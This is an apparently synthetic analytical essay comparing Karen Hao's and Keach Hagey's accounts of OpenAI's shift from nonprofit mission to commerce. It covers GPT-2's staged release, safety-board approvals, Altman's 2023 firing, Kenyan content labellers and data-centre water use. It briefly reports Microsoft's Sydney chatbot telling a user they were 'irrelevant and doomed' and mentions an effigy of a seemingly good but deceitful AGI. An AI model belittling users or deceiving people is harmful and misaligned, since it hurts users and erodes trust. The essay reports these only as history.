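# Karen Hao and Keach Hagey on commercial ambition and OpenAI's mission

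## What OpenAI promised, and what Karen Hao reported from inside it in 2020

OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, began in December 2015 as a nonprofit research lab. Its founders, among them the investor Sam Altman, the entrepreneur Elon Musk, the engineer Greg Brockman and the researcher Ilya Sutskever, promised to develop advanced AI for everyone's benefit. OpenAI is now a for-profit business under a nonprofit's oversight, and people still disagree over whether the need for money undid that promise. The journalist Karen Hao thinks it did. She first argued this in a magazine profile, *The Messy, Secretive Reality behind OpenAI's Bid to Save the World* (2020), and then at length in the book *Empire of AI* (2025). Keach Hagey, a reporter at The Wall Street Journal, covers many of the same events in a biography of Altman, *The Optimist* (2025), and judges them more mildly.

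OpenAI began as a nonprofit with no shareholders to repay. Musk, the investor Peter Thiel and others committed $1 billion, and OpenAI promised to share its research, code and patents, according to *OpenAI Under Fire* in the newsletter The Batch. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* reproduces an exchange from three weeks before the launch in which Musk, who had doubts about the legal form, suggested an ordinary company with a nonprofit beside it. The others kept to the nonprofit. In *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, Willison (2026) compared the statements in OpenAI's yearly tax filings. In the early ones, OpenAI said it had no need to generate a financial return and wanted to share its plans openly. By 2024 it had cut the statement to a single sentence that did not mention safety.

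In 2018 OpenAI restated its aims in a short document, the Charter, which gives its mission as ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. OpenAI defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". It also made an unusual promise, known as the merge-and-assist clause, to stop competing with and start helping any safety-minded project that shared its values and came close to AGI first. This would typically happen once the project had a better-than-even chance of success within two years. OpenAI said it feared a race that left no time for safety precautions. It was already retreating from openness. It still published most of its research, but it expected safety and security concerns to reduce that in future.

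In March 2019 OpenAI set up a capped-profit company under the nonprofit, and OpenAI (2019) wrote in the announcement that it would need to invest billions of dollars. Fortune (2019) explained that OpenAI's corporate rivals often had their own cloud computing businesses and did not pay market rates for server time. Musk, the biggest early donor, had also reduced his commitment when he left the board in 2018. The new company's first investors could earn at most 100 times their stake, with anything beyond that going to the nonprofit. TechCrunch calculated that the cap on a $10 million investment would apply only after $1 billion in returns. The nonprofit board controlled the company. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake, and those who did could not vote where investors' interests and the mission might conflict. For the time being OpenAI would develop technology, "not commercial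 products", and it hoped to wait until it had created safe AGI before working out how to make a return.

Four months later Microsoft invested $1 billion. OpenAI called Microsoft its "preferred partner" for commercialising its research and agreed to use Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, exclusively. Microsoft got no special claim to any AGI, according to Inverse's *OpenAI's idealism was no match for capitalism*. So OpenAI had a way to reach the market well before it had AGI, though it did not yet have a product to sell.

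### Three things "compromised" can mean

People who say that OpenAI compromised its mission are often making different accusations, and evidence for one may do little for another.

- The openness claim: OpenAI stopped sharing its research and became secretive.
- The control claim: safety checks, and the nonprofit board's authority over the business, gave way to products and investors.
- The recruitment claim: from the start, the mission served as a means of attracting talent and money.

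The openness claim is the easiest to check, since anyone can see what a laboratory publishes, but it is also the least damning by itself. OpenAI could hold back a dangerous system because it took the mission seriously, so the motive for the secrecy matters as much as the secrecy. Establishing the control claim requires a case in which the mission conflicted with making money and OpenAI chose the money. The recruitment claim is harder still to establish, because it is about what the founders privately intended, and a sincere mission also attracts people. A February 2016 email that OpenAI later published urged the founders to "seek out the best people in the world" and to achieve something soon that would make key talent take notice. The email shows how much recruiting mattered to them, but not that they disbelieved what they told recruits.

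### What Hao saw and heard

Hao began covering AI for MIT Technology Review in 2018. She told Cambridge Day that she pitched a profile of OpenAI because a series of announcements in 2018 and 2019, including its new company structure, suggested that the organisation was going through a lot of change. OpenAI let her into its office for three days in August 2019. She also did nearly three dozen interviews with current and former employees, collaborators, friends and outside experts, and drew on some internal documents. Many of the insiders insisted on anonymity because they lacked permission to speak or feared retaliation.

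This is decent evidence about OpenAI's culture but weaker evidence about its decisions. Three days is long enough to notice how people talk and what they are guarded about. Anonymous interviews can show that someone complained, but readers can't tell how many colleagues agreed or who had a grudge. The documents are more reliable because nobody wrote them for a reporter.

Hao's main finding was that OpenAI's private conduct did not match "what the company publicly espouses". Digests such as Slashdot's *The Messy, Secretive Reality Behind OpenAI's Bid To Save the World* (2020) brought this finding to a wider audience. She reported that fierce competitiveness and growing pressure for funds had, over time, eroded the founding ideals of transparency, openness and collaboration. From employees' accounts, she concluded that OpenAI was obsessed with keeping secrets, protecting its image and retaining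 their loyalty.

OpenAI had become more secretive since its early years. In 2016 it had given outsiders full access to Gym, its software for training AI systems by trial and error. By the time of Hao's visit, according to the summary in *OpenAI Under Fire*, it was keeping some projects quiet, making employees sign non-disclosure agreements and forbidding them to talk to the press. These practices are common at technology companies and look odd at OpenAI mainly because its name suggests openness.

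Outsiders argued most about GPT-2, a language model (a program that continues a piece of text) that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI declined to release it in full, saying that people might misuse it, and described the decision as a publication experiment in its announcement, *Better language models*. MIT Technology Review (2019) reported that some researchers thought this was a smart precaution and others thought it was a publicity stunt. OpenAI revised its stance in May and went on to release the model in stages, reaching a version half the full size in August. Hao reported that critics thought OpenAI had dramatised the model by withholding it.

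OpenAI had a reasonable reply in its *GPT-2 6-month follow-up*. It said that it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated the model, that nobody had yet publicly released a full-size version, and that two other teams had explicitly adopted similar staged releases. Even if OpenAI's caution was a stunt, other laboratories treated it as a workable norm. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, was still defending that caution in 2025, by then against OpenAI itself. Fortune (2025) reported his complaint that a company post on safety was rewriting "the history of GPT-2 in a concerning way".

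GPT-2 is ambiguous evidence because a careful laboratory and a publicity-hungry one could both have done what OpenAI did. OpenAI's decision certainly made it less open, but it is unclear whether commerce was the reason, since the reason OpenAI gave was one it had already announced in its Charter a year earlier.

Hao also reported that OpenAI tied employees' pay to how well they adhered to the Charter. Brockman recited the document "like scripture". The Next Web's *OpenAI's flagging techno-utopianianism exposes tensions between business and public benefits* (2020) picked out that detail and the religious language throughout Hao's article. Employees worked long hours and treated AI research, in Hao's words, "not as a job but as an identity". Hao opens her article by reporting that they voted every year on when AGI would arrive, and that half the laboratory bet on it coming within 15 years.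 People who make that bet and learn the Charter by heart seem to believe in the mission, though one can read all this as a company using a creed to keep its staff.

The profile supports only one of the three claims well, the one about openness. OpenAI had become more secretive but still benefited from a name and reputation that dated from before the change. On the control claim, Hao could show that OpenAI was under commercial pressure, because it needed a great deal of money and had taken on a partner with commercial hopes. But in 2019 OpenAI had no product that anyone could rush out over a safety objection, and the profile's reported findings include no case of investors overruling the board. Hao was more cautious about the recruitment claim. The Next Web noted that she "stops short of dismissing its humanitarian mission", and her own verb, "erode", implies that there was something to erode.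 Some retellings were harsher. The Batch wrote that OpenAI had "swapped its ideals for cash".

### Brockman's defence, and Hao's use of it

Brockman, then OpenAI's chairman and chief technology officer, gave Hao two answers to the worry that investors would bend the mission. One was that they had agreed not to. They had put their money in on the understanding that the mission came before their returns, and the paperwork bears Brockman out. Investors and employees alike signed agreements, which opened with a large purple box of warning text, accepting that the company's duty to the Charter came first even if it cost them some or all of their stake. That is a real constraint, but it only works if the nonprofit board is willing to enforce it against people whose money OpenAI will need again next year. Nobody could know in 2019 whether it would be. (The board's dismissal of Altman in November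 2023, reversed within days, is the episode people usually turn to on this question.)

His other answer was that the main danger was falling behind, not investors. If OpenAI lost its place at the front of the field, it would lose its influence over how AGI turned out, and the mission would fail.

Hao builds her main charge on this second answer. If the mission depends on staying in front, then it also requires whatever staying in front requires, and OpenAI had picked an expensive way to do it. Some researchers thought the techniques needed for AGI already existed and only had to be scaled up and assembled, while others expected to need an entirely new approach. Hao placed OpenAI almost exclusively in the first camp, in a passage that readers quoted on the forum Tildes under the heading *The messy, secretive reality behind OpenAI's bid to save the world*. She wrote that most of its breakthroughs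 came from putting far greater computing power into ideas from other laboratories. That kind of lead lasts only as long as the spending does, so OpenAI needs more money every year. It therefore needs investors and, sooner or later, something to sell. It also has good reason to keep its methods from competitors. OpenAI can move away from its founding ideals without anyone deciding to abandon the mission, because each step looks from inside like loyalty to those ideals.

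This is a better argument than the accusation of hypocrisy that many readers took from the profile, because it holds even if everyone at OpenAI is sincere. Hao shows where Brockman's premise leads, but not that it is false. He may have been right that a laboratory without leading systems has little say in what the others do. OpenAI had committed itself to that view in the Charter, where it wrote that "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient".

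The merge-and-assist clause makes the difficulty sharper. OpenAI had written in the Charter that it would consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others to build beneficial AGI. Brockman once said that "our goal isn't to be the ones to build it", a remark quoted in Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, which campaigners wrote to hold OpenAI to its founding purpose. On that view, OpenAI should welcome a careful rival taking the lead, but on the view Brockman gave Hao, it is hard to see when OpenAI would ever willingly step aside. The two views are compatible if falling behind is dangerous only when the leader is careless, but then a great deal depends on how OpenAI judges its competitors, and it has an interest in judging them harshly. OpenAI went on citing the clause for some years, for instance in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, as part of a structure meant to align its incentives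 with a good outcome. Euronews (2026) reported that the principles OpenAI published in April 2026 no longer contain the promise.

Brockman also drew criticism at the time for his answer when Hao asked about bringing ethics and social perspectives into the technical work. He doubted that trying to "bake in everything you might possibly need" from the beginning would succeed. Inverse took this to mean that he saw ethics as an extra to add later. That seems a stretch, because he was rejecting the strategy of anticipating everything, which a person can do while caring a good deal about ethics. Hao's observation that the workforce had very little diversity is more relevant, since Dario Amodei, the research director, had told her that safety research needed variety.

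### How people took it

Musk, who had left the board two years earlier, responded to the profile on Twitter by calling for transparency and regulation. He added that his confidence in Amodei "for safety is not high", which was odd because Hao's portrait of Amodei was fairly sympathetic, as Inverse noted. The posts drew attention to the profile but added no evidence. Musk was hardly a neutral party, since he had left citing a conflict with the AI work at his car company, Tesla.

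Altman responded in an email to OpenAI's staff, which the public did not see at the time. Hao later obtained the email and described it in *Empire of AI*. Altman acknowledged a gap between OpenAI's image and the reality, and proposed adjusting the messaging to address it. He considered the leak of internal documents the most serious issue.

Hao thinks the email confirms her profile, which described the company as secretive and preoccupied with its image, because Altman responded by worrying about the leak and how OpenAI looked. The email is good evidence of that secrecy and concern with image, since it is an admission to insiders by the person with the most reason to deny it. A kinder reading of his remedy is that he thought the changes since 2015 were right and the public's picture of OpenAI was outdated, in which case correcting it was the honest thing to do. The weight he gave the leak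 counts against this reading, because someone who mainly wanted outsiders to understand OpenAI better might have minded less that they had learned something about it.

Some AI researchers thought Hao had been too harsh. Rao Kambhampati, a past president of the main American association for AI research who had himself criticized OpenAI, said the piece had the tone of a hit piece "but without an actual hit". A poster quoted this with approval in *Any response from OpenAI (or EA in general) about the Technology Review*, a discussion among effective altruists, whose movement tries to work out how to do the most good and takes risks from advanced AI seriously. One participant suggested that Hao had looked for weak points, found none and published anyway, and that the lesson was not to trust her again.

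Others in the thread pushed back. One agreed that the tone was more accusing than the content, but thought the two main criticisms were clear and fairly reasonable. This participant argued that people will expect openness from a company called OpenAI, and that most of them will never hear that the Charter changed the terms. The participant also thought the company had exaggerated. They supported holding GPT-2 back but disliked the air of "it's too dangerous and powerful to release", and noted that OpenAI's announcement of the Microsoft deal described building a platform "which will scale to AGI", without the words "attempt" or "hope". Someone answered that people say the same about DeepMind, IBM's medical AI and self-driving cars. That is true, but OpenAI had asked the public to hold it to a higher standard than those companies.

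One participant called it a red flag in the culture that staff made the work their identity, because that kind of investment leads to burnout. A reader on the Tildes thread found little new in the profile and defended the secrecy as early practice for keeping a dangerous discovery quiet, in case the laboratory ever made one. Another reader there had suspected from the start that the GPT-2 release was partly a stunt to bring in investment, and was still unsure after finishing the article.

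The charge that the profile's tone was harsher than its findings justified seems about half right. It has some force against anyone who read the profile as proof that OpenAI had sold out, since Hao had not caught investors or managers overriding a safety decision. It has much less force against her conclusion that OpenAI had grown secretive and competitive and no longer matched its public image. Altman's email concedes a good part of that conclusion. The Batch took a middle position that few others did, saying it would be happy to see OpenAI's employees and investors do very well financially and objecting only to the secrecy and the hype.

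OpenAI refused to speak to Hao for the next three years, according to The Nation (2025), and when she was working on *Empire of AI*, its communications team withdrew an invitation to interview employees at its headquarters. She never again had the kind of access she had for three days in 2019, so to report on what happened once OpenAI had products to sell, she had to rely largely on people willing to talk without the company's approval.

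## Insiders' accounts of OpenAI's business and release decisions

For *Empire of AI*, Hao interviewed more than 90 current and former OpenAI executives and employees and drew on company memos and chat messages, according to Deck's *The True Threat of OpenAI* (2025). Big Think puts the total at more than 260 people, including others close to the company. In a Mashable interview, republished as Creative Collaboration's *'Empire of AI' author on OpenAI's cult of AGI* (2025), Hao said that OpenAI at first agreed to cooperate, talked with her for almost six months and then changed its mind. She suspects that she annoyed the company by writing to employees directly when the talks dragged on, and that it had other authors to choose from.

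Altman at first resisted Hagey's biography, *The Optimist*, but later gave her several long interviews. Her publisher, W. W. Norton, puts the total number of interviews for the book at more than 200. The Goodreads description lists more than 250, including interviews with Altman's family, friends, teachers and investors.

Shortly before Hao's and Hagey's books came out in May 2025, Altman posted that OpenAI had taken part in only two of the forthcoming books about it, Hagey's and one by the journalist Ashlee Vance. He wrote that Hagey and Vance were trying to get things right, while some people were "so intent on twisting things". He didn't name Hao or dispute any particular claim.

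The Economist's *OpenAI's Sam Altman is a visionary with a trustworthiness problem* described Hagey's book as more or less the authorised version and thought that Hao's lack of access gave her account "more bite". Both positions have drawbacks. Hagey could put accusations to Altman, but she had to decide how much room to give his answers. Hao probably heard more from people who had left unhappy. Still, the two agree on most events, and Transformer's *Book Review* found that Hao corroborated virtually everything in Hagey's book. That is reassuring, but only a handful of people witnessed the boardroom scenes, so the two writers probably often relied on the same sources.

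### Microsoft, Anthropic and ChatGPT

OpenAI took on investors in 2019 because it needed the money. The company said so at the time, and Hao later gave the same reason to Hendrix (2023) in *The Saga at OpenAI*.

Hao reports that OpenAI's safety researchers were stunned to learn how much of its technology Altman had promised to Microsoft, because the terms did not match what they had understood from him. In 2020 OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3, a much larger successor to GPT-2. Hao writes that Altman had decided on both the Microsoft deal and this release in advance, while letting dissenters think they had a say. These passages appear in *Sam Altman's track record of manipulation*, a selection of quotations from her book that a reader chose to show Altman at his worst. The claim that he manoeuvred people on purpose is Hao's interpretation of what insiders told her.

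Dario Amodei, the research director, and several colleagues left soon afterwards and founded a rival company, Anthropic, in 2021. People at OpenAI called it "the divorce". The Economist concluded from the two books that Altman had alienated these researchers, who worried about safety. It is only an inference that OpenAI's commercial decisions caused the split. Those who left did object to the Microsoft terms and the sale of GPT-3, but they also distrusted Altman. Anthropic later raised large sums from investors and sold its models. This suggests that its founders objected more to how OpenAI was doing business than to business itself, though it doesn't mean they were insincere.

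The disagreement between safety staff and product staff continued without them. According to Hao, in 2022, before OpenAI released the image generator DALL-E 2, Altman privately agreed with the safety team that the company was investing too little in their work and privately pressed the product team to keep going.

ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022. A year later, Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in The Atlantic that OpenAI's leaders had hurried it out after hearing that Anthropic was working on a chatbot. They described a launch so quiet that many employees, including some in safety roles, did not notice it (quoted in Willison, 2023). Some who did notice bet on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week. The highest guess was 100,000, but it had a million users within five days.

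The guesses in the betting pool suggest that OpenAI hurried more because of rivalry than in hope of immediate revenue, since people who expected a commercial hit would have guessed higher. *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024) reports that Helen Toner, a director on the nonprofit board when ChatGPT was released, said in 2024 that the board had learned of it on Twitter. The betting pool partly excuses this omission, which later became notorious. If Altman thought of ChatGPT as a minor preview, he may not have thought it worth a call. But a board that exists to oversee the release of powerful AI might reasonably expect to hear about a public release.

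Commerce mattered much more at OpenAI after ChatGPT succeeded. Hao told Hendrix that the product staff and the colleagues who feared catastrophe each thought ChatGPT had proved them right. The product staff saw a reason to launch more and stay ahead, while the others saw 100 million people using a system in ways nobody had planned for, including abuse.

### The GPT-4 approvals and the test in India

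That same winter OpenAI was preparing a more capable model, GPT-4. Significant releases were supposed to go through the Deployment Safety Board, a joint committee of OpenAI and Microsoft people. Microsoft has written that the two companies set up the board's procedures in 2021 to review powerful models before their first release, and that they used those procedures for GPT-4.

Altman told the nonprofit board that the joint safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Toner later found that the safety board had approved only one. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* recounts this from an excerpt of Hagey's book that The Wall Street Journal published in early 2025.

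Hao describes a day-long meeting at which Altman praised the safety procedures for GPT-4 to the directors. Afterwards an employee mentioned to one of them that there had already been a breach. Microsoft had released GPT-4 to a limited number of users in India without the joint safety board's approval. Altman had spent the whole day with the directors and had not brought it up. (The complaint assumes that he already knew.)

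Some evidence for the test dates from the time. On 23 November 2022 a user in India wrote on Microsoft's support forum that a chatbot named Sydney had called them "irrelevant and doomed". Fortune (2023) could not confirm that the replies were authentic, but Microsoft confirmed that Sydney was a precursor of the chatbot in its search engine, Bing. The post matters because it does not come from someone who fell out with Altman, as most of what we know about these months does.

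We can learn something about candour from the three enhancements, but very little about money. If Toner is right, Altman told the directors something false about a safety check. He might have done it to keep a product on schedule, to get through an awkward meeting, or because he had not checked. We also can't tell from the false count whether the joint safety board would have rejected the other two enhancements.

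The test in India is stronger evidence of commercial pressure, but the pressure seems to have come from Microsoft. Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, wrote in *OpenAI #12* that Altman "allowed" the test, but a later article in Madhyamam, *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, reports that OpenAI advised against it and Microsoft went ahead anyway. The article summarises a 2026 investigation in The New Yorker. Its account fits a 2023 Wall Street Journal report, relayed by TechYes, that OpenAI had warned Microsoft not to put GPT-4 into Bing too early.

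If that is what happened, OpenAI's judgement about safety was sound, but it could not make Microsoft, its biggest investor, follow it. This is about as close as the insiders come to describing a commercial plan overriding a safety check. The choice was Microsoft's, so it is not quite a case of OpenAI choosing money over its mission. OpenAI's own fault was failing to keep its directors informed.

That failure matters for the mission even if greed played no part in it. The nonprofit board could overrule the business only on matters it knew about, and a director who believes the approvals are in order has no reason to step in.

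Something similar happened in 2023 with GPT-4 Turbo, an updated and cheaper version of GPT-4. Altman told Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, that he thought OpenAI's legal team had cleared the model to skip review by the joint safety board. Murati asked Jason Kwon, who oversaw the legal team, and Kwon did not know where Altman had got that impression. Even Mowshowitz, who thinks Altman deserved to be fired, says that skipping the review "was not crazy" in this case, though he objects to what Altman said about the lawyers.

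### The 2023 firing and the exit agreements

By the autumn of 2023 the directors had other reasons to doubt Altman. That summer one director had learned by chance that something was odd about the OpenAI Startup Fund, which invested $175 million in young companies. Drawing on Hagey's excerpt, Al-Sibai reports in *This Appears to Be Why Sam Altman Actually Got Fired by OpenAI* that the board found out, after months of asking, that Altman personally owned the fund. Altman said that the arrangement was temporary and made for tax reasons, and that he did not benefit from it. Of all the complaints, this one comes closest to suggesting a personal financial motive, but the directors had evidence only that he had concealed his ownership, not that he had profited from it.

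Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and a director, then contacted Toner and suggested she speak to Murati. Murati complained that Brockman, who reported to her, went over her head to Altman whenever they disagreed. When she gave Altman feedback, he brought the head of human resources to their one-to-one meetings until she promised not to share it with the board. Sutskever collected dozens of examples of alleged dishonesty, many with screenshots from Murati. Transformer stresses that these two executives, not the independent directors, started the process, contrary to what most people had assumed.

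The most serious accusation was that Altman misrepresented one director's view of another. After Toner published an article he disliked, Altman told Sutskever that another director, Tasha McCauley, thought Toner should leave the board over it. McCauley had not said this. In Hao's telling, when the directors confronted Altman during the crisis, he mumbled, "Well, I thought you could have said that. I don't know." This is close to an admission, though the account comes from people who opposed him in the dispute.

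On 16 November four of the six directors voted to dismiss Altman, and they told him the next day. Publicly, they said only that he had not been "consistently candid". Because this explained so little, reporters looked for a larger cause. The Star-Advertiser's *Inside OpenAI's crisis over the future of artificial intelligence* described a clash between people alarmed by AI's power and people who saw "a once-in-a-lifetime profit and prestige bonanza". That month Hao told Hendrix that the two factions had split the leadership, but that nobody outside knew why the board had acted.

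The books mostly support a narrower explanation of Altman's firing. Mowshowitz, summing up Hagey's excerpt, argues that the directors fired him for ordinary misconduct by a chief executive, and that Altman's allies spread the story of a plot by safety campaigners. Mowshowitz seems right about the directors' main reasons, but he separates misconduct from safety a little too sharply, because several of the lies on the list were about safety reviews.

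Altman's return is better evidence of commercial power than his dismissal is. The directors would not explain themselves, partly to protect Murati as their source. She and other executives gave them 30 minutes to explain or resign, and said the whole executive team would quit otherwise. Microsoft, whose data centres OpenAI depended on, offered Altman and Brockman jobs running a new AI team. Thrive Capital, an investment firm, had been about to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. It put the purchase on hold and let it be known that the deal depended on Altman's return. Nearly all the employees, including Murati and Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to leave, and the board gave in.

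Many of those employees had millions of dollars at stake, but they had also just lost a boss they liked without being told why, so the letter doesn't prove that they signed for the money. The episode does show that the nonprofit board was willing to act against the people running the business but could not enforce its decision, which Brockman's paperwork had left unclear in 2019.

In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise it or mention the agreements. Those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. Altman said that he hadn't known about the threat to equity and was embarrassed by it, and that OpenAI had never actually taken anyone's shares back. Vox then published company documents with his signature that gave OpenAI the power to take them. OpenAI dropped the terms.

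The documents establish the practice, so less depends on who described it, though the motive is still an inference. Former employees' silence benefits a company that sells shares to investors, but it also benefits any chief executive who dislikes criticism. The agreements also affect how we should read both books, since they gave some people with something to say a strong financial reason to keep quiet.

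Transformer cites this episode to argue that Hagey is "sometimes too quick to give Altman the last word". Hao, by contrast, treats it as another example of Altman's lying. The criticism of Hagey seems fair here, because although Altman's signature does not prove that he read the page, it is a good reason to challenge his denial.

Jan Leike, who co-led the team working on how to control AI systems much smarter than people, resigned that same month. According to Hao, Altman said that Leike was not worried about how much computing power OpenAI had committed to the team. Two days later Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Unlike most of the other insiders, he made his claim under his own name. A commercial explanation is plausible because OpenAI's products needed the same scarce computing power, but we can't tell from his statement alone where the computing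 power went.

### What Hao and Hagey conclude

Hao concludes that OpenAI betrayed its mission. She criticises its competitors almost as harshly, and thinks their leaders are in the same struggle for power. Hagey mainly argues that OpenAI's structure was unstable from the start, because a nonprofit board cannot hold power over investors when the company depends on their money. She attributes much of Altman's conduct to a salesman's habits and a dislike of conflict. One of his former partners at Y Combinator, the start-up programme he ran before OpenAI, told her, "He is moral. He tries to do the right thing." The partner added that Altman avoided conflict and sometimes moved so fast that he broke trust.

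Reviewers disagree about how mild Hagey's portrait of Altman is. The Economist's reviewer thinks that she "explains away" some of his behaviour and seems to believe that the end justifies the means. Transformer's reviewer found both books' portraits damning but preferred Hagey's overall, thinking that Hao's polemics often undermined her reporting. Book Marks' page on *The Optimist* quotes Tim Wu's review in The New York Times, which called the book "No hagiography", and Benjamin Wallace-Wells of The New Yorker, who called it more conventional than Hao's but "quite compelling".

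Hagey's conclusion is in one respect bleaker than Hao's. If OpenAI betrayed its mission, better people might have kept to it, but if the structure could never have worked, even a scrupulous chief executive would have faced the same pressure from investors. The events of November 2023 support Hagey's view, because the board lost even though it had the legal authority and, by most accounts, a good case. But the directors handled the dispute badly. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI could easily have carried on under someone else if Altman had not been willing to threaten the company's collapse. A board that had explained itself on the first day might have won, so one defeat doesn't prove that no nonprofit board could succeed.

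Money explains the Microsoft deal and a good part of Altman's return. It also helps explain a change that Hao reports from 2024. OpenAI's contract had a clause for deciding when it had reached AGI and could stop sharing its technology with Microsoft, but Altman told staff, "We all think differently now," and said there would be no clean cutoff. Money is a much weaker explanation for the small lies Hao describes. She writes that at Loopt, his first start-up, Altman sometimes lied about details so trivial that it was hard to see why he bothered.

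Rivalry explains the timing of ChatGPT's release better than revenue does. Over a longer period the two are hard to separate, because a laboratory with the best models can raise money more easily. Hao told Mashable that Altman had long pushed for models that were good at writing code because he thought they would entrench OpenAI's lead.

Altman's character explains things that money and rivalry can't, because he behaved similarly before OpenAI. Senior staff at Loopt twice tried to get its board to remove him, partly over his honesty. Hagey also reports that he talked up the privacy dangers of Loopt's location tracking to make the company look unusually careful, and critics accused OpenAI of doing the same with the dangers of GPT-2. His character can also explain why the directors didn't know what was going on, but the investors and the employees' shares are needed to explain why the directors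 lost within five days once they knew and acted.

Hao knew the sceptics' view that talk of AI saving or destroying humanity was a way to sell products, so she was surprised to meet people whose "voices were quivering" when they described the danger. She also reports that Sutskever burned a wooden effigy at a company retreat to represent an AGI that had seemed good but turned out to be deceitful. It is hard to believe that people like this were only pretending. Big Think summarises her view as being that the fear may have been real while the mission still worked as marketing, motivating employees and attracting investors. Even if the mission had those effects, that does not show the founders invented it to produce them.

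Altman's own beliefs are harder to determine. In 2024, when safety researchers questioned him about his plans for a chip company, he asked how long they would be willing to delay a cure for cancer to avoid risks. He quickly added that for a risk of extinction the delay should perhaps be "infinitely long". In *On Sam Altman*, a review of Hagey's book, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) points out that Altman used to speak openly about AI killing everyone but went very quiet about it after November 2023. Häggström asks whether Altman had seen new evidence that we are safe or had simply realised that such talk was bad for business. He still did not know after reading the book, even though Hagey had interviewed Altman for hours.

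## Hao's reporting on workers and data centres, and the comparison with empire

Hagey's biography focuses on Altman and the people around him. Hao also travelled to Kenya, Chile, Uruguay and Colombia to find out whom OpenAI's growth was harming. Her book, *Empire of AI*, won the National Book Critics Circle Award for nonfiction and the New York Public Library's Helen Bernstein award for journalism. Its title refers to her conclusion that OpenAI and its rivals behave like colonial powers.

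### The Kenyan workers

The reporting from Kenya concerns OpenAI directly. GPT-3 was hard to sell because it was prone to producing violent, sexist and racist text, so OpenAI wanted a second AI system to filter out such text before users saw it. To train the filter, people had to read tens of thousands of examples and label each one by type. In November 2021 OpenAI began sending the examples to Sama, a San Francisco outsourcing firm with an office in Nairobi.

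Perrigo (2023) had reported this before Hao did, in the TIME article *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*, using contracts, payslips and interviews with four anonymous employees. About three dozen workers took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour, while OpenAI paid Sama $12.50. The minimum wage for a receptionist in Nairobi was $1.52. Sama said that its workers could earn up to $3.74 and that the $12.50 also covered infrastructure, benefits and supervisors.

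Hao found workers willing to be named. One of them, Mophat Okinyi, read descriptions of child abuse and bestiality for the team that handled sexual content. In The Wall Street Journal's *The Hidden Workforce That Helped Filter Violence and Abuse Out of ChatGPT* (2023), a podcast episode built on Hao's reporting, he said the texts had made him keep his distance from his young stepdaughter. He hid the nature of the work from his wife. One evening he brought home the fish she had asked for and found that she and the girl had moved out. A colleague who labelled violent text had nightmares and asked his brother to stay with him before he slept.

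The evidence on workload is inconsistent. Employees told Perrigo they had to label 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, but Sama said 70. According to Deck, Hao's book gives Okinyi's quota as 15,000 a month, or several hundred a day. The passages grew longer over time, so the figures may describe different months. The evidence of harm is more consistent, but it rests on the workers' own accounts. Hao may also have met some of TIME's anonymous sources. Sama offered counselling, but Okinyi said the counsellors asked him how his day had been and what his plans were.

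OpenAI said that Sama was responsible for pay and counselling, and that OpenAI had understood workers could opt out without penalty. This is a partial defence, because OpenAI did not set the wages, but its researchers reviewed the texts before sending them and so knew what the job involved.

Sama cancelled the work in February 2022, eight months early. It said OpenAI had asked it to collect images for a separate project, including some in illegal categories. OpenAI called this a miscommunication. Most of the workers lost a monthly bonus of about $70, and some lost their jobs. One told Perrigo that staff had objected to the cancellation because the work "was a way to provide for our families". Another former worker, Mathenge, told TheWrap that getting work during the pandemic was "a blessing in itself". The workers complained mainly about the pay and the lack of care, and several were proud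 of having made ChatGPT safer.

Commercial pressure explains little here. OpenAI's three contracts with Sama were worth about $200,000 in total, and Microsoft had invested $1 billion two years earlier, so OpenAI could easily have doubled the sum. It seems more likely that OpenAI bought labour the way other technology companies did and didn't look closely. This is a serious failing for an organisation that promised to benefit all of humanity, perhaps more so because it would have cost little to avoid. But it is poor evidence that investors forced OpenAI into it.

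### The data centres

In Hao's main Chilean case, Google sought approval in 2019 for a data centre in Cerrillos, on the edge of Santiago, during a long drought. A local water group, MOSACAT, read the 347-page filing and found that the cooling system could take 169 litres of drinking water a second. Residents voted against the project in a local referendum that year, according to LSE, and Google later announced that it would use less water-intensive cooling. WIRED (2025) reports that Google halted the project in 2024, after a court ordered it to reconsider the possible effects of climate change on the aquifer.

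OpenAI's growth can't have caused this dispute, since Google filed its plans three years before ChatGPT came out. Microsoft, which supplied OpenAI's computing power, has since announced a data centre in nearby Quilicura. That project is more closely connected to OpenAI, but Microsoft has many other customers.

The book's clearest evidence about OpenAI's own water use comes from Iowa, where OpenAI trained GPT-4 in Microsoft's data centres during a drought. In one month of training, those centres consumed about 11.5 million gallons, or 6% of the local district's water.

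Hao also reports on a Google project in Uruguay. The environment ministry there refused to disclose how much water Google wanted, calling the figures proprietary, until the sociology researcher Daniel Pena sued and won in 2023. Google had wanted two million gallons a day, as much as 55,000 people use. It later switched to waterless cooling and cut the project to a third of its size.

These cases support Hao's complaint about secrecy more than they support the idea that local people were powerless or united. A researcher told Disconnect that most people in Cerrillos had at first welcomed Google's plan as a sign of progress. Mozur found Chilean scientists and officials trying to join the AI boom while activists in Cerrillos fought the data centres it depends on.

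### The thousandfold error

In the book, Hao wrote that the Cerrillos data centre could use more than 1,000 times as much water as the area's population of about 88,000. In November, Andy Masley (2025) showed in *Empire of AI is wildly misleading about AI water use* that this could not be right. Her figures implied that each resident used less than 0.2 litres a day for all purposes, but an adult needs to drink at least two litres. Masley headed an effective altruism organisation in Washington and called himself "just some guy", not an expert.

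Hao had relied on a reply from the local water authority, which put residential use in 2019 at about 5.1 million. She took the unit to be litres, but it was cubic metres, each of which is 1,000 litres. Google's 169 litres a second comes to 5.33 billion litres a year and the residents used 5.10 billion, so the correct ratio is 1.045 rather than the book's 1,045.

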